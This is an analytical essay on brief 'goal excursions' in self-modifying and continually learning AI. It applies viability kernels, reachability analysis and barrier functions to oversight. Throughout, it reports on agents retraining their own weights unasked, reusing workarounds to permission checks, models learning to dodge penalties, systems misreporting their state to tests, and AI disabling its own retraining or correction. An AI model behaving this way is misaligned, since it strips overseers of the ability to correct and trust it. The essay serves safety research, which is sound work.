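# Guarding against brief goal excursions in self-modifying or continually learning AI

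## Brief goal excursions and lasting harm

A goal excursion is a limited period in which an AI system acts on goals its operators would not accept. Excursions are a particular concern in systems that keep learning while people use them and in systems that can change their own memory, tools, code or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). Such a system can pick up a bad goal after its developers have finished testing it. It may later lose that goal, but this does not undo what it did in the meantime.

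Suppose a small clinic runs an assistant with long-term memory on its enquiries desk. At nine in the evening, after several complaints about slow replies, the assistant saves a note to its memory that any open ticket is a failure, whatever the reason. Following the note, it deletes complaints it cannot resolve and e-mails a patient's file to an outside contractor to settle a dispute. At seven the next morning, a routine clean-up of old notes deletes this one, and the assistant behaves as it did before. A test at noon would find nothing wrong with the assistant, but the contractor would still have the patient's file, and the clinic would have to try to recover the complaints from a backup.

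In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe a longer case in which a research agent's long-term memory shifts its attitudes over months, sometimes because the agent has deliberately revised its values and sometimes for no reason it can identify. They use the case to examine the hypothesis that repeated modification generally makes an aligned system misaligned, which they think is probably false of current agents. The ten-hour episode at the clinic requires only one bad update and a delay before something removes it, so it does not depend on that hypothesis.

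"Goal excursion" is not an established term, and the closest existing terms don't specify how long a departure lasts or whether the agent returns to its original goal. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as an agent changing its governing objective without authorisation from an authenticated source. In that paper's example, an agent fixing an authentication bug is still on task if it goes on to update a related security library, but has drifted if it starts tuning unrelated database queries. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests whether the agent's behaviour departs from its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

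A goal excursion differs from a single mistaken action. The clinic's assistant might delete the wrong folder because it misread a file name, even though its goals were correct throughout, and its next action would probably be fine. During an excursion, successive actions serve the same wrong aim, so one harmful act is a reason to expect another. An excursion can also pass without any harmful act if the system has no opportunity for one.

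*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes goals that start out aligned and diverge as they change over time. Such slow drift may never leave the acceptable range, or it may cross the limit and begin an excursion. A single overwritten instruction can also begin an excursion, without any drift. If the goals never return to the acceptable range, the misalignment is permanent, but three hours in, nobody can tell this from a brief excursion. Operators therefore have to respond before they know which one they face.

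### What can change, and how quickly

The weights of most language models in use today do not change in response to users. Developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, so people use the same model that evaluators tested. According to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026), continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 683 papers, still described deployed models as largely static. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* counts this as a protection, since bad actors could otherwise talk a model into racism.

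The parts around the weights are much less fixed. Chen and colleagues call an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions or feedback update something it will use again, such as a memory entry, a tool definition, a stored skill or a workflow rule. A memory entry is the quickest of these to alter, because it takes only one write, and it can affect the next task that retrieves it. It can also have no effect until much later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious document that corrupts an agent's memory during a routine web search and alters the agent's behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later, with no visible anomaly at either point.

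An agent can change a prompt as quickly as it can save a text file. Several copies of the coding agent Claude Code may work from one shared file of notes and instructions, CLAUDE.md, so an edit by one copy can reach the others while they work. Even the transcript of an unfinished task can change an agent's goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* describes a stock-trading simulation in which recent agents told to maximise profit kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers started them from the transcripts of weaker agents that had already drifted, the recent agents often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

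Tools and surrounding code take longer to change because the agent has to write something that runs, but the change then takes effect every time anything calls that code. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One retains nothing from the episode, while the other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it in later workflows. A model trained on those workflows may inherit the shortcut.

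At least one commercial product changes its model's weights during use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its Tab model throughout the day. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, and Cursor trains it on the suggestions that users accept or reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for the company's coding agent. Each cycle takes about five hours. It gathers billions of tokens of user interaction, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and deploys the new version. On at least two occasions, this process taught the model to avoid penalties instead of doing the work. This is continual learning without self-modification, because the company's training pipeline, rather than the model, changes the weights.

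In two experiments from the autumn of 2026, the model itself controlled the change. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an openly available model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and a limited number of test runs. They blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to work out each new value by reasoning and write it in with code. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen, and the sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family submitted an edit that its own tests had not supported, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. The study measured performance in mathematics, not goals, but it shows that a model can rewrite its weights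 within an afternoon and can go ahead with a ruinous edit.

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a coding agent that retrained its own underlying model without being asked to. The same open model powered both the agent and the application it maintained, which translated plain English into an invented query language and at first got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples the agent chose, and installed the new version, which then also powered future instances of the agent. Agents proposed this more often when weights and training tools were within reach and less often when there was an obvious fix in the application. They completed the full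 update less reliably than they proposed it.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways that updates meant to improve an AI's work could also change its goals. First, training on the job rewards success at the job, and nobody has selected its data with alignment in mind. Second, an agent that notices a conflict between its goals may resolve it by reflection and save the conclusion, which would previously have been lost when the chat ended. Third, copies that share a memory can pass the new goal to one another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that the habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights that learning changes. If users who object to a refusal mostly turn out to have good reasons, a model that learns from their satisfaction will refuse less and less, even without an attacker. These are arguments about mechanism,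 with no estimate of how often a goal would change or for how long.

### Damage to the world and damage to the way back

An excursion can cause two sorts of permanent loss. In the first, the world cannot return to its earlier state, for example because someone has read a secret or the only copy of some data is gone. Robots can also cause bodily injury. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that failures of embodied systems can lead directly to physical harm, and expects the widest exposure in future robots that combine memory, tool use and self-evolution. Whether an act causes this sort of loss depends partly on preparation, since a deleted database can be restored if last night's backup works.

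In the second, the AI system itself cannot return to its old goals, because it has altered the process that would have corrected it or has put copies of itself where that process does not reach. Gong and colleagues distinguish the part of a self-improving system that proposes updates from the evaluator that guides the choice among them, and point out that either may change. Revising the evaluator based on outputs it has already approved can reinforce its blind spots. If an excursion alters the evaluator, an update that would restore the old goals may score badly and be rejected. Irregular's experiment contains a mild version of this problem, because any later instance of that coding agent, including one asked to repair the shared model, would run on the altered weights.

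The other obstacle is that an agent can make copies of itself. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* generally favours agents that keep everything they learn in text files over agents whose weights change, because text is easier to inspect and reset. It concedes that a text-based agent is also easier to duplicate, since it can copy its personality files and start new agents from them without stealing any weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights.

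The two losses can occur separately. The patient's file was not fully restored, even though the clinic's assistant recovered completely. A system that has quietly disabled its own rollback may have harmed no one so far and may still behave acceptably by every current measure, but it has lost the means of staying acceptable. It has left what control theorists call the viability kernel, the set of acceptable states from which some available control can keep the system acceptable forever.

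Some outcomes fit both categories. Irregular found that a model its agent had fine-tuned could retain sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source file, so deleting that file would not have removed the information from the model. It also found that self-modification could remove a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service that ran on the shared model.

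### How exposure adds up

A short excursion is less dangerous than a long one, and a simple model gives a first idea of how much less. Suppose that during an excursion irreversible acts occur at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that one act makes the next neither more nor less likely. Divide an excursion of T hours into n short steps. The chance of an irreversible act in any one step is about rT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rT) as the steps shrink. The chance of at least one irreversible act is therefore

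P = 1 − exp(−rT).

If r is 0.01 an hour, an assumed figure that corresponds to one irreversible act in a hundred hours of misdirected work, then P over ten hours is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. If 100 copies of the assistant go through the same ten hours independently, their rates add and P becomes 1 − exp(−10), which is above 99.9%. To hold the risk to 1%, an operator would have to end the excursion within about an hour for a single copy, or within 36 seconds for 100 copies.

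That result depends largely on the copies failing independently, which they don't if they share a fault. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of entering a ten-hour excursion in a given month. If the 100 copies go wrong separately, the chance of at least one irreversible act that month is about 9%, and there will usually be only one. If a fault in shared memory sends them all wrong together, the chance falls to about 1%, but the operator should then expect around ten irreversible acts within ten hours. The average is 0.1 acts per month in both cases. Because a shared fault makes bad months rarer but much worse, a long clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

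Real copies can share a fault in many ways. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a goal that arises in one running copy could reach others through shared codebases, memory files or system prompts, or through text on the internet, as happened when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler for a period. Redwood considers consistent, adversarial misalignment by this route quite unlikely in present models, because they plan poorly over long periods and are not stealthy enough, but expects the risk to grow as models improve in these areas. The constant rate is a simplification too. An agent that spends its first hours acquiring passwords can do more damage in its last hours, in which case the sum of the changing rate over the excursion replaces rT.

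An operator can reduce P by shortening T or lowering r. Noticing the excursion sooner shortens T, provided that somebody acts on the alarm. Limiting what the system can do in the meantime lowers r, for instance by requiring a person's approval before any deletion or outgoing message. A third aim is to restore acceptable goals and remove whatever the excursion left in memory, code, weights and copies. If that fails, T has no upper limit and the other two measures only delay the harm. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on what enters an agent's memory, what activates it and how to block a single action, but little on repairing everything derived from a bad update or testing whether the fault returns once the agent starts learning again.

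## Theory: the states from which safety can be kept

Limits on an AI system must take effect before it reaches a point from which no correction can keep it acceptable. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has methods for finding that point. It describes a system in four parts. The state is a list of numbers that contains everything about the present that matters for the future, such as a car's position, direction and speed. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. A control is an influence the operator can choose, such as braking, and a disturbance is one the operator can't choose, such as a gust of wind. In symbols, dx/dt = f(x, u, d), where x is the state, u the control, d the disturbance and f the dynamics.

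Suppose that a single number x measures how misaligned an AI system is. At x = 0 its goals are exactly the intended ones, and its operators accept anything up to 1. The number changes according to

dx/dt = 0.5x − u, with u between 0 and 0.3.

The term 0.5x makes misalignment grow faster the larger it is, as might happen if a system with slightly wrong goals learns from experience gathered while pursuing them. The control u is correction, such as retraining or removing bad notes from memory, and 0.3 is the fastest rate the operators can manage. All these numbers are invented. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also models alignment as a single variable, a quantity between 0 and 1 that safety work maintains and that decays as the gap widens between what an agent can measure and what people can verify.

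At x = 0.4, misalignment grows at 0.2 per unit of time, and a correction of 0.2 holds it still. At 0.8 it grows at 0.4, which is more than the operators can cancel. With full correction the solution from 0.8 is

x(t) = 0.6 + 0.2 exp(0.5t),

which reaches 1 after 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, time units. With no correction it would get there after about 0.45. Operators who tested the system at 0.8 would find it acceptable, although all they could do by then is postpone the excursion.

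### The viability kernel and the regulation map

The dividing line is 0.6, where full correction exactly matches the growth. From any state between 0 and 0.6 the operators can keep the system acceptable forever, and from any state above 0.6 they cannot. The interval from 0 to 0.6 is the viability kernel of this example. For an acceptable set K, the general definition is

Viab(K) = {x₀ in K : some choice of controls keeps x(t) in K for every t ≥ 0}.

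The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin built a theory around this set. According to *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011), he began in 1976 by translating the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. "Chance" became the range of ways a system may develop, and "necessity" the limits it must stay within at every moment. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, trace the geometric idea to the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who described an organism's physiological limits as a boundary around the states in which it is alive. They distinguish dying, which takes time and happens inside the boundary, from death, which happens at the moment of crossing, so in their terms the system at 0.8 is dying.

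*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a model of a lake that receives phosphorus from nearby farms. A state is acceptable if the phosphorus concentration is low enough for the water to stay clear and the farms can still release the minimum they need. In one marked state, the lake is still clear, but the concentration will pass its limit even if the farmers cut their input as fast as they are prepared to. For states outside the kernel, the paper's options include relaxing the limits, allowing stronger controls and altering the lake itself. In the one-variable example, raising the maximum correction from 0.3 to 0.4 would extend the kernel to 0.8, and raising it to 0.5 would make every acceptable state viable.

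A regulation map lists, for each state in the kernel, the controls that keep the system in the kernel. When x is strictly between 0 and 0.6, the operators can use any correction, including none, because they can still change it later. At 0 they must switch correction off, since x cannot be negative, and at 0.6 they must use the full 0.3. The map alone therefore gives no early warning, because the operators' choices stay unrestricted until x reaches 0.6. At that point, even a moment of weaker correction puts the system in a state from which full correction can't bring it back.

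### Computing the kernel

In one dimension, algebra is enough to find the kernel. For harder cases there is an algorithm, which is easiest to follow in discrete steps. Replace the equation with x(next) = 1.5x − u, which advances the system by one time unit using its current rate of change. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, set out the procedure:

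K₀ = K

Kₙ₊₁ = {x in Kₙ : some control u takes x to a state in Kₙ}

The procedure starts with the acceptable set, removes every state from which no control leads back into what remains, and repeats until nothing changes. In the example, K₀ runs from 0 to 1. A state x remains after the first pass if 1.5x − 0.3 is at most 1, so K₁ runs from 0 to 0.867. The second pass requires 1.5x − 0.3 to be at most 0.867, which lowers the upper bound to 0.778. After n passes the upper bound is 0.6 + 0.4(2/3)ⁿ, or 0.607 after ten.

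The set that remains after n passes contains the states from which the system can last at least n steps. The state 0.8 remains after the first pass but is removed on the second, because under full correction the system moves from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 1.05. An unfinished calculation therefore includes states from which the system will later fail. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) describes a more cautious method, which is to use any smaller set within which the controls can keep the system forever. The interval from 0 to 0.3 is one such set, and it contains no unsafe states, although it leaves out many safe ones.

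On a continuous range the passes in this example never end, so a computer works with a finite grid of states. Rounding to the grid can cause the program to treat an unsafe state as safe. Suppose the grid points are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Under full correction, 0.7 moves to 0.75, which the program may round back to 0.7. It then keeps 0.7 as viable, although the true limit is 0.6. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) notes that the estimate from the standard algorithm, devised by the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre, generally includes some points outside the real kernel, and that their share shrinks as the grid becomes finer.

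Liniger and Lygeros avoid the error by assuming that rounding always shifts the state in the worst direction. A simplified version of their method retains a grid point only if every state within half a grid step of it can return to the neighbourhood of another retained point. In the example this removes 0.7 and also 0.6, because 0.65 moves to 0.675 even under full correction. The points from 0 to 0.5 remain. This set is slightly too small, which is safer than one that is too large.

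They tested both calculations on miniature race cars, for which an acceptable state is any state on the track. Only about 35% of the grid points on the track, each a combination of position, direction and speed in their simplified model, lay in the viability kernel. From the others, the car could not stay on the track. Restricting the car's path planner to the kernel also cut its median planning time in simulation from 44 milliseconds to about 1, because it no longer evaluated paths that were going to fail.

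### Working backwards from failure

Reachability analysis approaches the same boundary from the other side. The backward reachable tube for a time T contains every state from which the system will fail within T, whatever the control. In the example, failure means that x exceeds 1, and the tube consists of all states above

0.6 + 0.4 exp(−0.5T).

The backward reachable tube of the failure set starts at 0.84 for T = 1, 0.75 for T = 2 and 0.63 for T = 5. As T grows without limit, its lower edge approaches 0.6. In that limit, the viability kernel is the part of the acceptable set outside the tube, so *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls the tube the "unviability kernel". The term "backward reachable tube" can be confusing because some writers also use it for the states from which a system can reach a target if it tries. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount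 Factors* (2023) avoids this confusion by calling the set of states from which failure is unavoidable the "inevitable" tube.

Engineers usually compute the tube from a value function. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from failure, which here is 1 − x. The value of a state is the smallest distance that the system will reach during the time T if the operators use the best possible control:

V(x, T) = max over controls of [ min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of ℓ(x(t)) ].

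The operators can prevent failure for at least time T if and only if V is zero or more. Starting from x = 0.8, V is 0.07 for T = 1 and −0.14 for T = 2, which agrees with an exit at time 1.39. From any state in the kernel, V is 1 − x for every T, because the best control never lets x rise above its starting point.

The calculation runs backwards in time. With no steps left, the value of a state is ℓ(x). With n + 1 steps left, it is the smaller of ℓ(x) and the best value obtainable at the next state with n steps left. In continuous time this recursion becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) shows that, in general, the states with V ≥ 0 form the viability kernel for the chosen period and the remaining states form the tube. According to *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for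 Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026), the long-run safe set computed this way contains every other set in which the controls can keep the system, so it restricts the system no more than safety requires.

### A rule for each moment

A map of safe states does not tell operators how hard to correct as the system nears the edge. A control barrier function turns the map into a rule that they can apply continuously. It is a function h that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it, and the rule limits how fast it may fall:

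dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some chosen α > 0.

If the system starts in the safe set, the rule keeps h at or above h(0)exp(−αt), which is never negative, so the system stays in the set. The function h counts as a control barrier function only if every state in the set has at least one available control that satisfies the rule.

In the example take h = 0.6 − x. Then dh/dt = u − 0.5x, and the rule becomes

u ≥ 0.5x − α(0.6 − x).

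With α = 1, the rule requires no correction up to x = 0.4, at least 0.15 at x = 0.5 and the full 0.3 at x = 0.6. It never requires more correction than the operators have available. With a larger α, the required correction starts later and rises more steeply. At α = 5, the rule requires nothing until x is about 0.545. A safety filter based on the rule would let through any correction that is already large enough and raise a smaller one to the minimum.

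Setting h to the distance from the edge of the acceptable set, h = 1 − x, is the obvious alternative, but it fails. With α = 1, it requires no correction until x reaches 0.667, by which time the system has already left the kernel. Above x = 0.867, it requires a correction larger than 0.3, which the operators cannot supply. A filter based only on the stated limit can therefore follow its rule until no available correction satisfies it.

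Subtracting 0.4 from the value function, which is V = 1 − x inside the kernel, gives the barrier function that works, 0.6 − x. *Safe Value Functions* proves that such a shift turns a whole class of value functions into control barrier functions, but not every value function is suitable. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* examines a version that gives less weight to later times and finds that it is flat throughout the safe set, so its slope gives a filter no basis for preferring one control to another. A common alternative in reachability work is to leave the system alone until it is almost at the boundary and then switch to the safest control. In the example, this would mean doing nothing until x is just below 0.6 and then correcting at full strength, which leaves hardly any room for a late or inaccurate measurement.

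### "Some control works" and "every disturbance is survived"

So far nothing has pushed against the operators. Suppose that users, deliberately or not, add a push d between 0 and 0.05:

dx/dt = 0.5x − u + d.

For the system to stay safe under every possible push, full correction has to cancel both the growth and the largest push, which lowers the limit from 0.6 to 0.5. A system at 0.55 can be kept safe if users leave it alone, but not if they keep pushing as hard as they can. If pushes could reach 0.4, no state would be safe, not even 0. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* calls an acceptable set with an empty kernel a repeller and looks for the states from which the system stays in the set longest. With pushes of up to 0.4, that state is 0, and the system would last about 3.6 time units under the worst push.

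Aubin and colleagues distinguish between starting points from which at least one possible course of events is acceptable and those from which every one is. Their treatment of disturbances covers the worst case, including rare events to which nobody can assign a probability. The discriminating kernel, which Liniger and Lygeros use, contains the states from which the controller can keep the system safe whatever the disturbance, provided it sees the current disturbance before it acts. The leadership kernel applies when the controller has to act first. An operator who chooses tonight's correction without knowing what users will do tomorrow is in this second, harder position.

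For AI systems, the distinction matters because the operators may not be the ones who choose u. The viability kernel requires only that a suitable control exists. If the AI system can refuse correction, or can edit the process that delivers it, the operators have to treat its choices as a disturbance. In the example, a system that is free to set u to zero can leave the acceptable set from every state above 0, so the safe interval from 0 to 0.6 shrinks to the single point 0. Operators may therefore count only the correction that the system cannot block.

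### The objection that goals have no known state space

Engineers agree on what to measure in a car, but there is no agreed state variable x for an AI system's goals. Although developers can read every weight and memory entry of a model they run, they have no formula for computing x from those billions of numbers and no way to mark which combinations of them are acceptable. The state would also have to include everything else that affects later goals, such as tools, other copies of the system and the people who supply new experience. Otherwise, two systems with the same x today might develop quite differently, in which case x is not a state in the required sense.

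The dynamics are unknown too. The growth rate of 0.5 determined where the kernel ended. A rate of 0.4 would have put the limit at 0.75, and a rate of 0.6 at 0.5. Chu describes one attempt at a realistic model, which treats drift as a random process. An agent's behaviour spreads away from its starting point faster when its experience is more varied. Simulations with that model suggested substantial divergence after about 1,000 interactions, but Chu regards this as an order-of-magnitude figure, because real experience may vary much more or much less than the simulated kind. When a self-modifying system rewrites its own learning procedure, it also changes f, so a kernel computed for the old f may be wrong for the new one.

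Even with known dynamics, exact computation soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 100 million points in four dimensions, a trillion in six and 10²⁰ in ten. The race-car model had four dimensions, one of them coarsely divided, and its grids contained about 66 million and 157 million points. The cautious calculation on the finer grid took more than four and a half days. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* that constructing barrier functions is NP-hard in general, which means no efficient method for all cases is known.

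Finally, the system may misreport its state. An AI system that recognises a test may behave better during it, and a system with goals that correction would remove has a reason to do so. A faulty speedometer's errors, by contrast, do not depend on what the driver would do with a correct reading. Suppose that the true value of x is 0.55 and the tests always read 0.2 too low. The filter with α = 1 receives 0.35 and requires no correction, so the system leaves the kernel after about 0.17 time units, even though the filter's calculations are correct.

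Together, these points rule out any claim to have computed the viability kernel of a real AI system's goals. The available replies rely on weaker claims.

### What can be computed instead

One option is to replace goals with statistics of behaviour, as *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) does when it applies Aubin's theory to AI agents. Its system compares the agent's recent tool calls and transaction results with a reference period, checks whether the agent treats some groups of people differently, and looks for suspicious sequences, such as five transfers of $4,800 to one destination that would each look normal on their own. The system combines the results into an index between −1 and +1 and extends the trend to estimate when the agent will leave the acceptable set. The regulation map contains only moves that keep or tighten the operators' limits or stop the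 agent.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that this design always leaves an admissible control, because stopping is always allowed. The result is correct, but it helps only if the stop command takes effect and it is safe to abandon a task halfway. They also hypothesise, more strongly, that tightening the limits would be enough without a stop, but they leave quantitative tests for later work. They acknowledge that their measures may not cover goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a wrong goal that happened to match the right one in training, or some forms of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well to avoid correction.

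The trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* also relies on behaviour, which does not show goals directly. A wrong goal that has not yet affected an action leaves no trace in the record. Gradual drift may also produce no detectable anomaly at any single step, according to Chu, so a monitor has to compare many actions to find a change.

Operators don't need to measure goals if they define the acceptable set by permissions and effects. In the earlier clinic example, a situation could count as acceptable if the clinic can still recover every record. Suppose operators cannot intervene between the assistant's moves, so that any move open to it counts as a disturbance. The first pass of the kernel algorithm removes situations in which the assistant can delete records and there is no current backup, because its next move may be a deletion. The second removes those in which it can delete records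 and destroy the backup, because destroying the backup would lead to a situation that the first pass removed. The third removes those in which it has one of these powers and can grant itself the other. The result is a short list of safe combinations of permissions, which is valid whatever the assistant's goals are.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey a similar approach for power grids, robots and other physical systems. A language model supervises by adjusting targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the physical system stable. A safety filter checks the model's output before it takes effect, so engineers can treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance of limited size. If the conventional controller can tolerate disturbances of that size, the whole system stays within a margin that depends on how large the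 mistakes are and how often the model intervenes. Du and Chan present this as a design template rather than a theorem, and they call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

This approach protects only what someone has listed. The clinic's calculation doesn't account for e-mailing a patient's file to a contractor, because its acceptable set covers only the recovery of records. Adding outgoing messages would close that gap, but an assistant with wrong goals could still use permissions it needs for its job to give a patient harmful advice. A longer list of forbidden effects also limits the useful work the assistant can do.

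When a system has too many dimensions to compute an exact safe set on a grid, a neural network can learn an approximate one. Feng (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trains a network to estimate backward reachable tubes by starting at the final time and working back one window at a time. The resulting filter prevented collisions on tracks not used in training and on a physical radio-controlled car. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that such learned sets are only approximately safe and have no formal guarantee. A set that is too small reduces performance somewhat, but one that is too large lets the system enter states from which it can no longer be kept safe.

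Lutkus and colleagues show how to recover part of the guarantee. They compress the full state into a few variables and build the barrier function there. They then advance the real system by one step, compress the result, and compare it with what the simplified model predicts from the compressed starting state. If the two never differ by more than a known amount anywhere in the relevant region, a sufficiently cautious guarantee for the simplified model carries over to the real system. They demonstrate this on a cart that balances a pole and on two vehicles that avoid a collision. Researchers have begun to put learned filters on language models too, but the condition is much harder to establish there. It has to hold in states the model has never visited, which may include those in which its goals have gone wrong, and good results on a sample of tests cannot prove that it does.

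Operators can also make the guarantee conditional on stated assumptions. Alvarez and colleagues do this for the lake when farmers and officials disagree about how phosphorus behaves. They compute a guaranteed kernel, the states from which the lake can be kept acceptable even though the models conflict. In the one-variable example, suppose the growth rate is at most 0.6, the push from users is at most 0.05 and the tests understate x by at most 0.1. Full correction can then hold the true value at 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42. Because the reading may be 0.1 too low, operators have to keep the reading at or below about 0.32, roughly half the original limit of 0.6.

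This guarantee applies only when its assumptions hold. Each of the three bounds needs evidence from outside the calculation, and a capable system may be able to violate them. It could raise its growth rate by changing how it learns, or learn to hide more of its misalignment from the tests. The operators of a self-modifying system therefore have to keep the learning procedure and the tests out of its reach, or include every change it could make to them among the disturbances.

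## Theory: overshoot, delay and return

An AI system that is certain to settle at the right goals may first move a long way from them. Suppose that an agent has some bad notes in its memory. Let y be the quantity of bad notes it has not yet used, and let x again measure its misalignment, with 1 as the most its operators accept. The agent works through the notes at a rate of 2y and deletes each one after use. Every unit of notes adds 5 to x, while routine retraining removes misalignment at a rate of x. This gives

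dx/dt = −x + 10y

dy/dt = −2y.

As before, the numbers are only illustrative. If the agent starts at x = 0 and y = 1, the solution is

x(t) = 10(exp(−t) − exp(−2t)), with y(t) = exp(−2t).

Both variables eventually decay to zero, but first x passes 1 after 0.12 time units, peaks at 2.5 after 0.69 and falls back to 1 at 2.18, so the excursion lasts about 2.06 time units. Operators who tested the agent's goals at the start would have found no misalignment, because the cause was still unused in its memory. When x starts at 0, its peak is 2.5 times the initial y, so the agent stays acceptable only if the initial y is at most 0.4.

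### Growth before decay

A standard check for stability is to compute the eigenvalues of the equations. These are the rates at which certain combinations of the variables grow or shrink without changing their proportions. Here they are −1 and −2, both negative, so every disturbance eventually disappears. The eigenvalues don't depend on the coefficient 10, but raising it to 100 would make x peak at 25.

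The starting state is the sum of two such combinations, one with x = 10 and y = 0, the other with x = −10 and y = 1. Their x values cancel at first, but the second combination shrinks twice as fast as the first, so x rises. In a normal system the combinations are at right angles, so two large ones cannot add up to a small state. If the eigenvalues are also negative, the state's distance from zero never increases. The agent's equations are non-normal, and the temporary rise in x is called transient growth. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) compares a non-normal system with a normal one that has the same eigenvalues. The normal system goes straight back to its resting point, while the non-normal one first moves away.

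The idea became prominent in the study of fluids. Smooth flows turn turbulent as they speed up, but eigenvalues often gave poor predictions of when this would happen in experiments. Researchers at first blamed nonlinear effects, according to *Data-driven transient growth analysis* (2025). *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues, 1993) attributed the mismatch to the amplification of small disturbances in flows whose eigenvalues are all stable.

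Two complications make a return less certain than the eigenvalues suggest. First, linear equations are usually an approximation that holds near the resting point. *Resistive tearing* (2024), a study of magnetised plasma, notes that transient growth can carry a system beyond the range where the approximation holds, so that a formally stable system becomes unstable. Suppose the agent in the example switches off its own retraining when its misalignment, x, reaches 2, which happens after 0.32 time units. This removes the −x term, so nothing lowers x any more. It climbs to about 4.6 as the agent uses up the remaining notes, and stays there.

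Disturbances may also keep coming. If users add bad notes at a steady rate of 0.2 per time unit, x settles at 1 instead of 0. Any faster steady rate eventually pushes the agent outside the acceptable set and keeps it there for as long as the notes keep arriving.

The analogy between fluids and an AI system's goals shows that eventual convergence is no evidence against an excursion on the way. Determining how strongly non-normal real agents are would require measuring how quickly their memory affects their goals.

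### How late an alarm can come

In the example with the notes, operators can shorten the excursion by deleting the remaining notes. If they do this when x passes 1, x starts to fall immediately. If they do it at the peak, x takes another 0.92 time units to return to 1, and the agent spends 1.49 time units outside the acceptable set instead of 2.06.

A late alarm is more serious when misalignment feeds on itself, as in the earlier one-variable example, dx/dt = 0.5x − u, where operators could apply a correction u of up to 0.3. Suppose that the system is at 0.3 when correction lapses. Then

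x(t) = 0.3 exp(0.5t),

which crosses 0.6, the edge of the viability kernel, after 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, time units. It reaches the limit of 1 after 2.41. An alarm that comes between those times is too late to prevent an excursion, and one set to go off at the limit itself would be late by about one time unit.

The delay margin is the longest operators can wait before correcting the system and still keep it acceptable. From a starting value x₀ it is 2 ln(0.6/x₀), which gives 3.58 time units from 0.1 and 0.36 from 0.5. Faster growth shrinks the margin more than proportionately. If misalignment grew at a rate of x instead of 0.5x, the kernel would end at 0.3, and a system that started at 0.3 would have no margin, compared with 1.39 time units in the original example. The margin also has to cover the time people take to respond to the alarm. If they need one time unit to read it, agree on what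 to do and start the correction, the alarm in the original example must come within 0.39 time units.

With a correction of at most 0.3, the system never returns once it has left the acceptable set. Now raise the maximum to 0.6. Full correction then exceeds the growth everywhere below 1.2, and from x = 1.1 the solution is

x(t) = 1.2 − 0.1 exp(0.5t),

which is back at 1 after about 1.39 time units. At exactly 1.2, full correction holds the system still. Above 1.2 it never returns.

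Detection delay, the time between the start of an excursion and the alarm, therefore determines whether the system returns and how long its return takes. The following figures assume that misalignment grows uncorrected until the alarm and that operators then respond immediately at full strength.

| Detection delay | Misalignment at the alarm | Total time outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
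| 0.20 | 1.11 | 1.69 |
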